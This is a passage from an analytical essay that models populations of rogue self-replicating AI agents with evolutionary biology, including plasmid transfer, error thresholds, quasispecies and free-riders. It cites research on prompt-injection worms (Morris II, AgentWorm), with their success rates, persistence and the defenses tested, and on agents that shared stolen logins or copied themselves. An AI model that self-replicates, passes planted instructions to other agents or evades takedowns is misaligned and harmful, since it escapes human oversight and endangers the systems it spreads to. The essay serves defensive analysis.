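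Suppose that T is 10%, c is 5% and L is 1% per generation. (These rates are invented, like the others for agents below.) While the code is rare, it spreads by 4% a generation, although it slows its carriers down. Later, more and more transfers reach agents that already have it, and its share settles at

p = 1 − L/(T − c) = 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80%

Starting from one agent in 1,000, it would take about 170 generations to reach half that level.

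When 80% of agents carry the code, the population leaves 4% fewer copies on average than it would without the code. A population that had been growing by 3% a generation would then shrink. The code spreads like a parasite, passing between agents even though its carriers leave fewer copies than other agents. The carriers are therefore not a replication-favoring variant.

Code persists if T > c + L. For bacteria that meet at random, T is proportional to their density. If the same were true of agents, a random takedown that removed half of them would cut T from 10% to 5%. Transfer would then only just offset the cost, and the code would slowly disappear. The same takedown would not, on average, change an ordinary variant's share.

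### Do real plasmids transfer fast enough?

Biologists disagree about how often plasmids meet this condition. Stewart and Levin concluded that plasmids could stay common under a broad range of realistic conditions, even if they greatly slowed the growth of their host cells. Skeptics replied that transfer is usually too rare.

*Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics* calculates how fast a plasmid must transfer between bacteria to spread despite slowing their growth. If bacteria grow at 0.2 per hour and the plasmid slows growth by 5%, carriers grow 0.01 per hour slower. Adding a plasmid loss rate of 0.001 per hour gives 0.011 per hour, which the transfer rate must exceed. With 100 million cells per milliliter, the transfer coefficient (the transfer rate divided by cell density) must therefore exceed 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ milliliters per cell per hour.

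Measured values fall on both sides of that threshold. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* (Dewan and Uecker, 2023) reports estimates from about 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. In *Bacteria from natural populations transfer plasmids mostly towards their kin*, rates for two plasmids ranged from the limit of detection, around 10⁻¹⁶, to just over 10⁻¹⁰, so only the fastest would come close to the threshold at that density. A standard laboratory strain gave and received plasmids at least as readily as any of the wild strains, so laboratory experiments may overestimate transfer in nature.

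Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000), in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*, proved that a slow plasmid can't persist in a single population just by carrying a useful gene. The gene can move to the chromosome, and cells that keep it without the plasmid then outcompete those still burdened by the plasmid. Bergstrom and colleagues found that a plasmid can persist if it carries locally useful genes into superior strains as they arrive, or if it moves back and forth between strains that don't compete. *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics*, by Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues (2021), reports that the conditions for persistence were less strict in a later model that let population size vary.

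The best evidence that transfer can be fast enough to offset slower growth comes from Lopatkin, Meredith and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*. They mixed *E. coli* carrying a plasmid that slowed growth by about 2% with *E. coli* lacking it, and used no antibiotic. They estimated that the plasmid needed a transfer rate of 0.002 per hour to persist and that its actual rate was about 0.01. It came to dominate the cultures, while a version that could not transfer disappeared within two weeks. Eight other plasmids also persisted throughout experiments lasting 14 to 20 days, one of them even though cells without it grew about three times as fast.

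Five of the nine plasmids were neutral or slightly helpful, though, so they needed little transfer to persist. The researchers also kept the bacteria growing by diluting them 10,000-fold every day, and transfer was almost 10,000 times slower in cells that had stopped growing. The experiment shows that transfer can maintain a plasmid that harms its host in a growing culture, but it may not do so in the many natural populations that grow slowly.

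Part of the disagreement may be about how much plasmids slow their hosts' reproduction rather than about transfer. Androsiuk and Tal (2026) argue in *Rethinking the plasmid paradox* that a plasmid slows cell division only if its demands affect the slowest step of division. Similarly, if an agent spends most of its time searching for a free host, code that uses a little extra computing time may not reduce its copying at all.

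### When code spreads but its inventor's lineage does not

Transfer speeds up the sweep of helpful code and changes which agents benefit. Suppose one agent in 1,000 invents code that gives its carriers an advantage of s = 5%, and nobody loses it. The odds that an agent carries the code then grow at T + s instead of s. The inventor's descendants gain share only while other agents lack the code, and by the end of the sweep their share is

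(1/1,000)^(T/(T + s))

| Transfer rate T | Generations for the code to take over | Final share of the inventor's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 100% |
| 1% | 230 | 32% |
| 5% | 138 | 3% |
| 10% | 92 | 1% |

With T at 10%, the code reaches nearly every agent in a third of the usual time, while the lineage where it arose grows from 0.1% of the population to 1%. Defenders who tracked only ancestry would see hardly any change. The code is also more likely to survive its first few generations, because each carrier leaves 1.15 new carriers on average. By Haldane's method, its chance of survival rises from 9% to about 25%.

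Bacteria show both patterns. Wolff and Garud (2025), in *Gene-specific selective sweeps are pervasive across human gut microbiomes*, searched about 30 common gut species for favored genes that had spread between people's gut bacteria, partly by horizontal transfer. *Rethinking evolutionary inference in metagenomic time series* warns that standard methods can miss such sweeps because they discard or average out the variable parts of the genome where the sweeps happen. *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome* found that whole lineages had swept in at least 66 groups of gut bacteria, including some that often exchange DNA. So exchanging genes doesn't rule out an ordinary sweep. To detect both kinds of sweep among rogue agents, defenders would have to track pieces of code as well as lineages.

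### Favored variants that block each other

Without transfer, two improvements in separate lineages compete, even if they would work well together. Biologists call this clonal interference, and Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski published an influential analysis of it in 1998. Suppose variant X has a 5% advantage over the residents and variant Y has 4%. Both gain share at first, but once X is common enough, Y declines and disappears. X also spreads more slowly, because its advantage over Y is only about 1%. Stanek and colleagues measured an example in *E. coli*, where the second half of the sweep was slow. They note that the delay can be severe, because the rivals that last long enough to matter tend to be strong.

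Clonal interference is more common when favored variants arise more often. About 2NUs surviving variants arise per generation, and a sweep lasts about 2 ln(N)/s generations, so roughly 4NU ln(N) other variants appear during one sweep, regardless of s. For 1,000 agents with U = 1 in 100,000, that is 0.3, so most sweeps would meet no serious rival. For 1,000 agents that look for improvements, with U = 1 in 100, it is about 280, and clonal interference would be normal.

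Transfer lets one agent acquire both improvements. If X and Y each make up 10% of a population of 10,000 and T is 1%, about two agents per generation get the second improvement from another agent. If the advantages add up, each of these agents starts a line with about a 15% chance of lasting, so a lasting combination would appear within about four generations. Without transfer, an X agent would have to develop Y's improvement independently.

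*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* tested this idea by comparing *E. coli* lines that could recombine DNA from different cells with lines that could not. As a beneficial mutation spread, the experiment repeatedly measured its carriers' advantage over rivals from the same culture. If that advantage shrank, the rivals were improving too. Recombination reduced this competition and sped up adaptation.

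Developers of self-improving agents have encountered a similar problem. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) observes that when such agents evolve in isolated branches, many promising early discoveries never contribute to later progress. Its method lets agents in a group share experience across branches.

### What AI agents have passed to one another

Parents can leave notes for their copies, but these notes stay within a lineage. Guan and colleagues' worm also shared information across lineages. Whenever an agent found login details, it sent them to a shared store, and another agent could use them moments later on a different machine. Agents also reserved targets so that no two attacked the same host at once.

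How far the worm spread depended on sharing and on everything else it did, so the experiment doesn't give a transfer rate. This kind of sharing may not produce a sweep, because a password that every agent can immediately use helps the whole population and gives no variant an advantage over another.

Experiments with self-spreading instructions come closer to plasmids. An early example was Morris II, a prompt that made AI email assistants pass it on in their messages. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Morris II's spread as limited to single hops that ended once the assistants stopped retrieving the poisoned text. They tested persistent instructions on agents using the OpenClaw framework. A trial succeeded if the receiving agent stored the instructions, carried them out and passed them on.

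Of 2,250 trials on an isolated test system, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model. In chains of up to five hops, each hop succeeded 86% to 96% of the time when agents passed on a fixed copy. The rate was only 74% when agents wrote out the instructions themselves, because the wording became vaguer along the way.

In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the instructions were still in place after five restarts, so the loss rate L is below about 0.7% per restart unless a person intervenes. Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents with a formula much like the one for plasmids, in which the final share is 1 minus the ratio of clean-up to transfer. If each agent met five others per cycle and people cleaned 5% of the carriers each cycle, 95% to 97% of agents would end up carrying the instructions. If people cleaned half the carriers each cycle,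 37% to 58% of agents would.

These are projections from an assumed number of contacts, and Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, since other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice. The agents were also not copying themselves, so the experiment measured how readily instructions move between agents, but not how many surviving copies a rogue agent would lose because of them.

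In one test of defenses, code spread without having its intended effect. The researchers blocked all the commands in the instructions from running, but 70% of agents still passed the instructions on, compared with 76% before. Running the agents' tools in a sealed environment kept the instructions from persisting and stopped the spread completely.

### Where agents differ from bacteria

Bacteria can reject plasmids too. According to Dewan and Uecker, some plasmids keep close relatives out of their cell, and some cells destroy foreign DNA when it arrives. But an agent can also inspect or test code to work out what it will do before adopting it, which a bacterium can't do with a plasmid, so T may depend on whether the code is useful. If agents accepted helpful code at a rate of 10% and harmful code at 1%, the harmful code in the first example would die out, because 1% is less than the 6% it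 needs.

It is uncertain how well agents would do this. Zhang and colleagues added written warnings to the agents' instructions, and the strictest version lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. In many of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent had read both the warning and the planted instructions, and followed the planted ones, which were more specific.

An agent can also rewrite the code it receives, so it might keep a useful function and delete the instruction to pass the code on. This is like moving a gene from a plasmid to the chromosome, but an agent could do it in one edit. Bergstrom and colleagues' argument would then apply more strongly, because usefulness would not sustain self-spreading code for long. Agents that want to help one another might still pass the function on deliberately.

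Code can also spread between agents that never meet. If it sits in a store that every agent can read, its spread doesn't depend on how many agents already carry it, and the transfer term becomes T(1 − p). With T at 10%, code that neither helps nor hinders replication would reach 90% of agents in 23 generations. It would need about 91 generations if it spread by contact, starting from one agent in 1,000. A shared store also creates a separate problem, free-riding, because agents can take from it without contributing.

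Compatibility limits how far code can spread between unrelated agents. Some plasmids work in many kinds of bacteria and others in only a few, and the same would be true of what agents exchange. Plain-text instructions can work with many models, unlike a fine-tuned adapter, but even text may need changes. When Zhang and colleagues moved their test to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, the original instructions did not work. A version the researchers adapted themselves succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the closest equivalent on OpenClaw.

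## How accurate must copying be for an advantage to last?

When Zhang and colleagues let agents reword the instructions they passed on, the wording became vaguer. Something similar could happen when an agent copies itself. If it writes a fresh prompt for each copy instead of copying the file, it will sometimes leave out whatever made it a good replicator. The sweep formulas so far assume that this never happens.

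### The error threshold

Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that a resident leaves, but only a fraction Q of them keep the heritable difference. Q is the variant's copy fidelity. The faulty copies behave like residents, and no resident ever regains the advantage. The variant then leaves (1 + s)Q copies of its own type for every copy a resident leaves. It lasts only if that number is above 1, so

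Q > 1/(1 + s)

A 5% advantage therefore lasts only if copying fidelity is above 95.2%. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived the general form of this condition in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved information. Biologists call the limit the error threshold.

Even above the threshold, the variant never reaches 100%, because its faulty copies keep adding residents. If we ignore chance, the variant's share in the next generation is p(1 + s)Q/(1 + sp). Setting this equal to p gives the share at which the variant settles:

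p = [(1 + s)Q − 1]/s

The table applies this to a variant with s = 5%.

| Copy fidelity | Growth relative to residents while rare, per generation | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +5.0% | 100% |
| 99% | +4.0% | 79% |
| 97% | +1.9% | 37% |
| 96% | +0.8% | 16% |
| 95% | −0.3% | 0 |

At 97% fidelity, the variant spreads only as fast as an exactly copied one with a 1.9% advantage, and its chance of surviving the first generations falls from 9.4% to about 3.6%.

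Longer messages need more accurate copying. If a message has ν symbols and each is copied correctly with probability q, then Q = q^ν, and the longest message that selection can maintain is about

ν_max = ln(1 + s)/(1 − q)

With one error per 1,000 characters, a 5% advantage can maintain only 49 characters and a tenfold advantage about 2,300. For a 5% advantage to maintain the 50 kilobytes of text that define an OpenClaw agent, copying would have to make fewer than about one error per million characters. That assumes every character matters, which is far from true of ordinary prose.

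For early life, the limit creates a puzzle known as Eigen's paradox, which Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) describe in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. The first molecules had to be short because they copied themselves inaccurately, but short molecules could not encode the machinery for accurate copying. Agents don't face this problem, because common operating systems come with tools for copying and checking files. The threshold matters for the parts that agents rewrite, summarize or retrain.

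### Losing the best type without dying out

A population that crosses the error threshold loses its best type but may keep growing. Biologists call this loss an error catastrophe, and *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes it from extinction. In one of the paper's examples, type 1 makes three copies and type 2 makes two, but type 1 makes errors twice as often. Faulty copies of type 1 become type 2, and faulty copies of type 2 die. When type 1 gets half of its copies wrong and type 2 a quarter, each leaves 1.5 good copies. If error rates rise any further, type 1 disappears, but the population doesn't die out until type 2 gets half of its copies wrong.

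So an error catastrophe depends on how the types compare with one another, while extinction depends on whether any of them can replace itself. Bull and colleagues argue that drugs that kill viruses by raising their mutation rate cause extinction, rather than the error catastrophe that some researchers have described. If defenders found a way to corrupt agents' copies, they might cause only an error catastrophe, which would remove the fastest copiers and leave a population that copies more slowly but tolerates errors better.

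### A cloud of related mutants

Just above the threshold, the best type is rare even though selection favors it. At 96% fidelity in the table, only 16% of agents carry the advantage. Eigen and Peter Schuster called such a mixture a quasispecies, a group of related mutants that keep producing one another. Its success depends on the average growth of the whole group, so a type can be common mainly because related types keep mutating into it.

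Bull and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this in the virus φ6. Researchers isolated an unusually fit virus and let it multiply under the same conditions as before. Its descendants' fitness fell back to that of the original culture, presumably because mutation had recreated the original mix of variants. If agents copied themselves this inaccurately, one captured agent could give defenders a misleading picture of the population it came from.

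### What can blur or remove the threshold

Eigen's sharp threshold comes from a model in which one sequence is best and all others are equally bad. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) works through a case in which the best sequence reproduces ten times as fast as the rest. The threshold becomes sharper as the sequence lengthens from 5 symbols to 100.

If each additional error instead lowers the growth rate by the same amount, there is no abrupt transition, as *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* likewise describes a case where average fitness and genetic structure fade gradually as errors increase.

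A prompt with many separate useful lines would probably keep its most important instructions and lose its refinements. Suppose the lines' benefits multiply together, and each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping any given line. Lines that raise the copying rate by more than about 2% would last, and the rest would slowly disappear.

Back mutation, in which a faulty copy regains what its ancestor lost, also removes the strict threshold. This could matter a great deal for agents. Suppose one rewrite in 20 drops the line instructing an agent to check its copies, which gave a 5% advantage in the first example. Fidelity is then 95%, just below the threshold, so without back mutation the line should disappear. But if 1% of the copies that residents make regain the line, because the model happens to write it again, about a third of the population will carry it indefinitely.

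In a small population, drift can remove the best type even when copying accuracy is above the threshold. Repeated chance losses of this kind let harmful mutations accumulate, a process biologists call Muller's ratchet.

Researchers have also disagreed about lethal errors. Claus Wilke objected in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that Eigen's model is unrealistic because every mutant in it can reproduce. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues in response that a threshold can occur with lethal mutants too, and that a high proportion of them can create a threshold where fitness otherwise falls gradually.

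Researchers also disagree about what happens beyond the threshold. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* describes the population there as no longer subject to natural selection. Tejero and colleagues calculate that the mutants' selection coefficient relative to the best type is exactly zero at the threshold and positive beyond it, where selection favors the mutants because errors harm them less. Selection appears to stop only because the standard model gives all mutants the same growth rate and accuracy. When Tejero and colleagues made some mutants more accurate than others, the population shifted toward the accurate ones.

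### Survival of the flattest

The same reasoning applies to two separate types that differ in how well they tolerate errors. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, write a type's overall growth as

σe^(−αμ)

where σ is how fast it copies itself, μ the average number of mutations per copy and α the share of mutations that are lethal. The other mutations have no effect.

Suppose type A has a fitness of 1.2 without mutations, and 80% of its mutations are lethal. Type B has a fitness of 1.0, and 20% of its mutations are lethal. The two grow equally fast when

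1.2e^(−0.8μ) = e^(−0.2μ)

or at μ = ln(1.2)/0.6, which is about 0.30 mutations per copy. At 0.1 mutations per copy, A is 13% ahead. At 0.5, B is 12% ahead. Biologists call B's victory "survival of the flattest", because on a graph of fitness against genetic change, A sits on a tall, narrow peak and B on a lower, flatter one.

A single B agent can also invade a population of A agents. Wilke and Adami report that a new mutant has a chance of taking over only if the cloud of descendants it would eventually produce grows faster than the established cloud. The mutant's own copying speed matters little.

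Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the prediction in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, gave one a mutation rate four times as high as the other's, and let both evolve for 1,000 generations. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two of those 12 it was more than ten times faster. The researchers then had the two strains in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain always won at low rates and always lost at high ones.

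*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) repeated the competitions and confirmed the results under the original conditions, in which the outcome switched at between about 0.9 and 3.7 mutations per copy. But the original study had used the same random starting conditions for every competition within a pair. With new starting conditions each time, the switch came at a higher mutation rate in eight of the 12 pairs, and one pair showed no clear pattern. Most of these rates are above those of real RNA viruses, which have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so the effect may be less common in nature than the experiment suggests.

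Other simulations also give mixed results. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, as expected if selection favored robustness. But in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, fragile types beat robust ones in all but one case, where the fragile type was already close to its error threshold.

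A might be an agent variant that depends on a tightly written script, and B one that runs on redundant plain-language instructions. If both copy their files exactly, μ is zero and A wins. B can win only if the agents rewrite themselves often and carelessly.

### Language models that copy themselves with errors

In Hintze's population of 100 tiny language models, accurate copying was itself the advantage. Each model passed on its genome by writing it out from memory, so the better it had memorized the genome, the fewer mutations it made.

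Hintze's first self-copying model produced 20 offspring in each of three generations. Each time, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mutation was lethal. One mutation garbled the name of the file where the offspring should have been saved. Hintze therefore designed a second ancestor with 48 "genes", lines that together determined settings such as the learning rate. A mutation in a gene could change a setting slightly without breaking the program.

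This ancestor founded the population of 100. With a fidelity of 5.5% and 24 offspring, it left about 1.3 exact copies on average, barely enough to replace itself. After 16 generations, fidelity had reached 92%. Each of the two mutations that swept the population deleted a line break, which disabled two genes. The first mutation made the network wider and the second raised its learning rate, and both helped the models memorize their genomes.

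In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by speed alone, without counting how many of their offspring worked. One mutant had destroyed its genes and was extremely fast because it hardly trained its offspring. In generation 17, it was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died in the next generation. In a rogue population, nobody would be selecting agents for speed, so a sterile agent would leave no descendants. But researchers measuring fitness could make the same mistake and rank a sterile variant first if they counted the copies an agent starts instead of the copies that go on to copy themselves.

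### When the weights themselves mutate

Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's 10,761 weights and changed a few at random. The program also contained a controller for a simple game in which the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each additional trial the controller handled correctly raised fitness by 20%.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy, and the lowest changed about one weight every 30 copies. The ancestor handled half the trials correctly, and its working descendants improved only to an average of 57–60%. More and more models lost the ability to copy themselves, and most populations at the highest rate died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster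 than selection can remove them. The code for copying took up most of the program, so most mutations that changed the program damaged the copying.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived by switching mutation off. In each, nearly all the working models had inserted the same two characters into the line of code that altered the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the models copied their weights exactly from then on. When Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that test died out.

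A variant that switches mutation off is itself replication-favoring. If errors ruin 10% of an ordinary agent's copies, an agent that makes no errors leaves 11% more working copies. It gains this advantage immediately, whereas the benefit of a rare useful mutation comes later, if at all.

### What it costs to teach a copy

Hintze's models were small enough to retrain every generation. To see whether a real language model could reproduce this way, Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, train an offspring on text it had generated. With 2 billion tokens, this took about two days on an H200, a data-center processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card.

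The offspring copied the genome well, and most of the genomes it wrote worked. But its margin over random guessing on seven standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. If each generation kept the same fraction, the next would have about a ninth of the original margin. Hintze estimates that training 100 better offspring, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze also had to teach Qwen3-0.6B its genome, because the model is too small to write one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger.

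These costs make it unlikely that capable models will soon evolve by training their successors from scratch. But the costs would hardly slow the spread of rogue agents, which can copy a finished weight file for far less.

### Does exact copying end adaptation?

Eigen noted that a system that copied itself perfectly could not evolve further. Adaptation works best when copying is just accurate enough to preserve what selection has already achieved. But selection pushes accuracy above that level, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so more accurate copiers leave more working offspring. In organisms, drift and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the mutation rate above zero. Language models can reduce their mutation rate to zero, as the twelve populations did, so Hintze concludes that their evolution may limit itself.

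Like the earlier objection about exact weight files, this conclusion holds only for agents that never change between one copy and the next. If an agent edits its prompt before copying itself, exact copying helps selection because it preserves each improvement. The agent's copying code can also stay the same while its notes change every day.

Another of Hintze's experiments comes close to this arrangement. In a single line of models, the genome by design varied only the 64 letters of the game controller, about four per offspring. At each step Hintze tested 20 offspring and continued with the best one that could reproduce. The controller was perfect after 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the populations with mutating weights never came close to a perfect controller in thousands of generations. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of protecting the copying code, because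 choosing the best offspring at each step was stronger selection than those populations faced. Still, the experiment shows that a model can keep copying itself while a part of it outside the copying code adapts.

Parts that did not affect selection decayed. In another lineage, Hintze's models carried 100 facts that had no effect on their success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the models could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Instructions that agents reword in every generation could decay in a similar way. A rule in the prompt against harming bystanders might disappear if it made no difference to copying, while a habit stored in exactly copied weights would remain.

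Selection could also favor agents that stop editing their prompts. If edits ruin 2% of copies, agents that never edit gain about 2% per generation on the rest, and the ratio of non-editors to editors nearly triples in 50 generations. But if an editing agent finds an improvement worth 10%, its descendants outgrow the non-editors by about 8% per generation. Non-editors would therefore do best when few improvements remain, while editors would do best when defenders keep changing the conditions. Agents that test their edits and undo the bad ones would lose fewer copies, so selection against editing would be weaker.

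Agents that stop editing may also be able to resume more easily than Hintze's twelve populations, which could no longer produce the mutation that would have switched mutation back on. An agent that has stopped editing still runs on a model that can read an error message and rewrite a prompt, so it could start again the next time a copy fails, unless its files are read-only or its instructions forbid changes.

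## Can free-riding variants invade and persist?

A variant's advantage can also change because the variant becomes common. Suppose the agents in a rogue population help one another. Some run a model for agents on weaker machines, some pass on stolen logins, and some send warnings when defenders start deleting agents. A free-riding variant takes this help and gives none, which saves it time and exposure. It has many contributors to take from while it is rare, but fewer as it spreads.

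Selection is frequency-dependent when s changes with the variant's share of the population, x. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes negative frequency dependence, in which a trait helps its carriers only while it is rare. Whether free-riding works this way depends on what contributors gain from their own contributions.

### When contributors get nothing extra

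Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021), in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, explain the basic problem with a public-goods game. Each of N unrelated players can contribute to a pool, which grows by a factor M and is then shared equally among all the players. Suppose each of ten agents can spend an hour looking for logins, and every hour of searching saves the group three hours of work. If all ten search, each spends one hour and saves three, a net gain of two hours. An agent that doesn't search still saves 2.7 hours thanks to the other nine, which is 0.7 hours more than it would gain by searching. That gap is 1 − M/N, however many of the others search.

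*Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* gives the two-player version, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a contributor pays c to give its partner a larger benefit b. In a whole population, where an agent's benefit depends on the share of contributors, 1 − x, helping changes each type's growth per generation by

contributor: b(1 − x) − c

free-rider: b(1 − x)

Free-riders have the same advantage, s = c, whatever their share of the population, so the usual sweep formula applies. If c is 5%, a single free-rider whose lineage survives the first few generations takes over a population of 1,000 agents in about 276 generations.

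The sweep also lowers everyone's growth. Suppose b is 20%, c is 5%, and agents without any help would decline by 10% a generation. A population of contributors would then grow by 5% a generation. Once free-riders made up more than a third of the population, it would shrink even if there were plenty of free hosts, and the free-riders' share would keep rising as it shrank. The free-riders can copy themselves, unlike the sterile mutant that ended one of Hintze's populations, but in this example they can't do it fast enough to survive without contributors.

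Warnings probably come close to this case. An agent that sends one already knows about the danger, so sending it brings only a cost.

### When contributors have first use

An agent that finds a login can use it before anyone else does, and an agent with a graphics processor (GPU) can answer its own queries first. That priority is worth little when there is enough for everyone and more when free-riders have made help scarce. In the simplest model, the free-rider's advantage falls in a straight line as its share rises:

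s(x) = c − ax

Here, *a* measures how much scarcity hurts free-riders compared with contributors. If *c* is 5% and *a* is 20%, free-riders' advantage is 3% when they make up a tenth of the population, zero when they make up a quarter (*c*/*a*), and −5% when they make up half. The next table puts this advantage into the replicator equation, starting from one free-rider in 1,000 agents. All these rates are invented.

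| Generation | Free-riders' share if s stays at 5% | Their share if s = 5% − 20% × x |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13% | 9% |
| 150 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 96% | 24% |
| 250 | 99.6% | 25% |

The two cases look the same for the first 50 generations. Defenders who measured s during that time would estimate it almost correctly but still wrongly expect a takeover.

We can tell whether two types can coexist, without working out the whole curve, by checking whether each gains share when it is rare (a mutual-invasion test). Rare free-riders gain if c is above zero. Rare contributors gain if a is greater than c, because the free-riders' advantage is c − a when nearly everyone is a free-rider. If both conditions hold, selection can't remove either type. If a is smaller than c, free-riders take over. If c is below zero, contributors take over, because an agent gains more from contributing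 than it loses. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes the same three outcomes for yeast, depending on how much of a burden an enzyme is to a cell and how much of the resulting sugar the cell captures.

The balance at 25% is stable because free-riders have an advantage below that share and a disadvantage above it, so they gain share at 20% and lose it at 30%. If their advantage rose with their share instead, the balance would be a tipping point, and whichever type exceeded its share there would take over.

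The pull back to 25% is weak, though, so a small deviation takes about 18 generations to halve. Drift would typically move the free-riders' share about 5 percentage points from 25% in a population of 1,000 and about 16 points in a population of 100, where it could easily eliminate them.

### Yeast that share sugar

The best-studied example is baker's yeast growing on table sugar. Yeast makes an enzyme that splits this sugar into glucose and fructose outside the cell, and about 99% of the product drifts away to other cells. A mutant without the gene for the enzyme avoids the burden of making it and eats what the others release. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden reported that the two types coexist in well-mixed cultures. According to *Games microbes play*, a talk abstract about this work, each type outperformed the other when rare.

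The 1% of glucose that a producer keeps gives it a substantial growth advantage when producers are rare and there is hardly any other glucose. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* argues that researchers had expected free-riders to win because they thought of the enzyme as a purely shared good.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked population size as well as the producers' share. They started 60 cultures with different densities and mixtures, and diluted them 667-fold each day for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started dense enough spiraled toward a balance with only 8.6% producers. Those that started too thin died out even as the producers' share rose, because there were too few producers to supply enough glucose.

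At the balance point, the mixed population was only about 3% smaller than one made up entirely of producers, but it was much more fragile. When the researchers diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold for one day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed ones died. Only one of six mixed cultures survived a sudden, lasting switch to 1,739-fold daily dilution, but all six survived when the researchers reached that level in two steps, ten days apart.

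If rogue agents depended on shared help in a similar way, the number of running agents might not show how vulnerable the population was. One severe takedown might then wipe out a population that would have survived the same pressure applied in stages. The comparison holds only if agents can't manage alone and the help breaks down when too few agents contribute, as the glucose supply does.

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a yeast population can do best with a mix of free-riders and cooperators. They also noted that wild strains differ in whether they make the enzyme. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 wild strains they examined from natural habitats made it, so free-riding yeast may be rare outside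 the laboratory.

### Viruses and programs that need others to copy them

Some free-riders can't reproduce alone. Defective viruses have lost part of their genome and use proteins that intact viruses make in the same cell. *Open questions in the social lives of viruses* reports that they arise in almost all viruses grown in tissue culture.

In *Experimental and mathematical insights*, Shirogane, Rousseau and colleagues (2021) studied a defective poliovirus that lacked the genes for its protein shell. On its own, it copied its genome but packaged none of the copies. When the researchers put four defective genomes into cells for every intact one, the cells produced about a hundredth of the usual amount of infectious virus. In a model fitted to their measurements, the defective genome was copied only 7.5% faster than the intact one but packaged at 2.2 times the rate. The researchers then passed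 both viruses together through eight rounds of infection. The amount of intact virus fell about tenfold, but both types persisted.

Variants that coexist can still fluctuate widely in number. Williams, Morales and colleagues (2016), in *Repeatable Population Dynamics among Vesicular Stomatitis Virus Lineages Evolved under High Co-infection*, grew five populations of a livestock virus for 20 days, starting with ten viruses per cell and moving 4% of the fluid to fresh cells each day. The intact virus, which normally reaches at least 100 million infectious particles per milliliter, sometimes fell to 10,000 or fewer, but each time it had recovered by the next measurement. The swings were similar in all five populations and became smaller after the tenth day. The counting method can't detect defective viruses, so the researchers inferred their rise and fall from changes in the number of intact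 ones.

The same pattern appeared in Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). A single changed bit could make a program measure its own length as 45, so that its offspring lacked the copying code. These offspring, called parasites, ran the copying code of nearby programs instead. According to Ray's page *parasites* (1996), they could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

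Parasites had to find copying code within a few hundred instructions of their own position. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to find any. Their failed calls counted as errors, which moved them up the queue for deletion, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations cycled repeatedly.

In both systems, a single measurement of s could mislead in either direction, because its sign depends on the stage of the cycle.

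### What keeps free-riders in check

If a contributor keeps a fraction k of the benefit b for itself and everyone shares the rest equally, it gains kb − c relative to a free-rider. With b at 20% and c at 5%, keeping more than a quarter would stop free-riders from spreading. Yeast keeps only 1%, but each bit of glucose is worth more to a starving cell, so even that share can bring producers back when they are rare. *Games microbes play* adds that plentiful glucose switches the enzyme off, so yeast makes it mostly when free-riders have made glucose scarce. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* lists partial privatization among several defenses that microbes have evolved.

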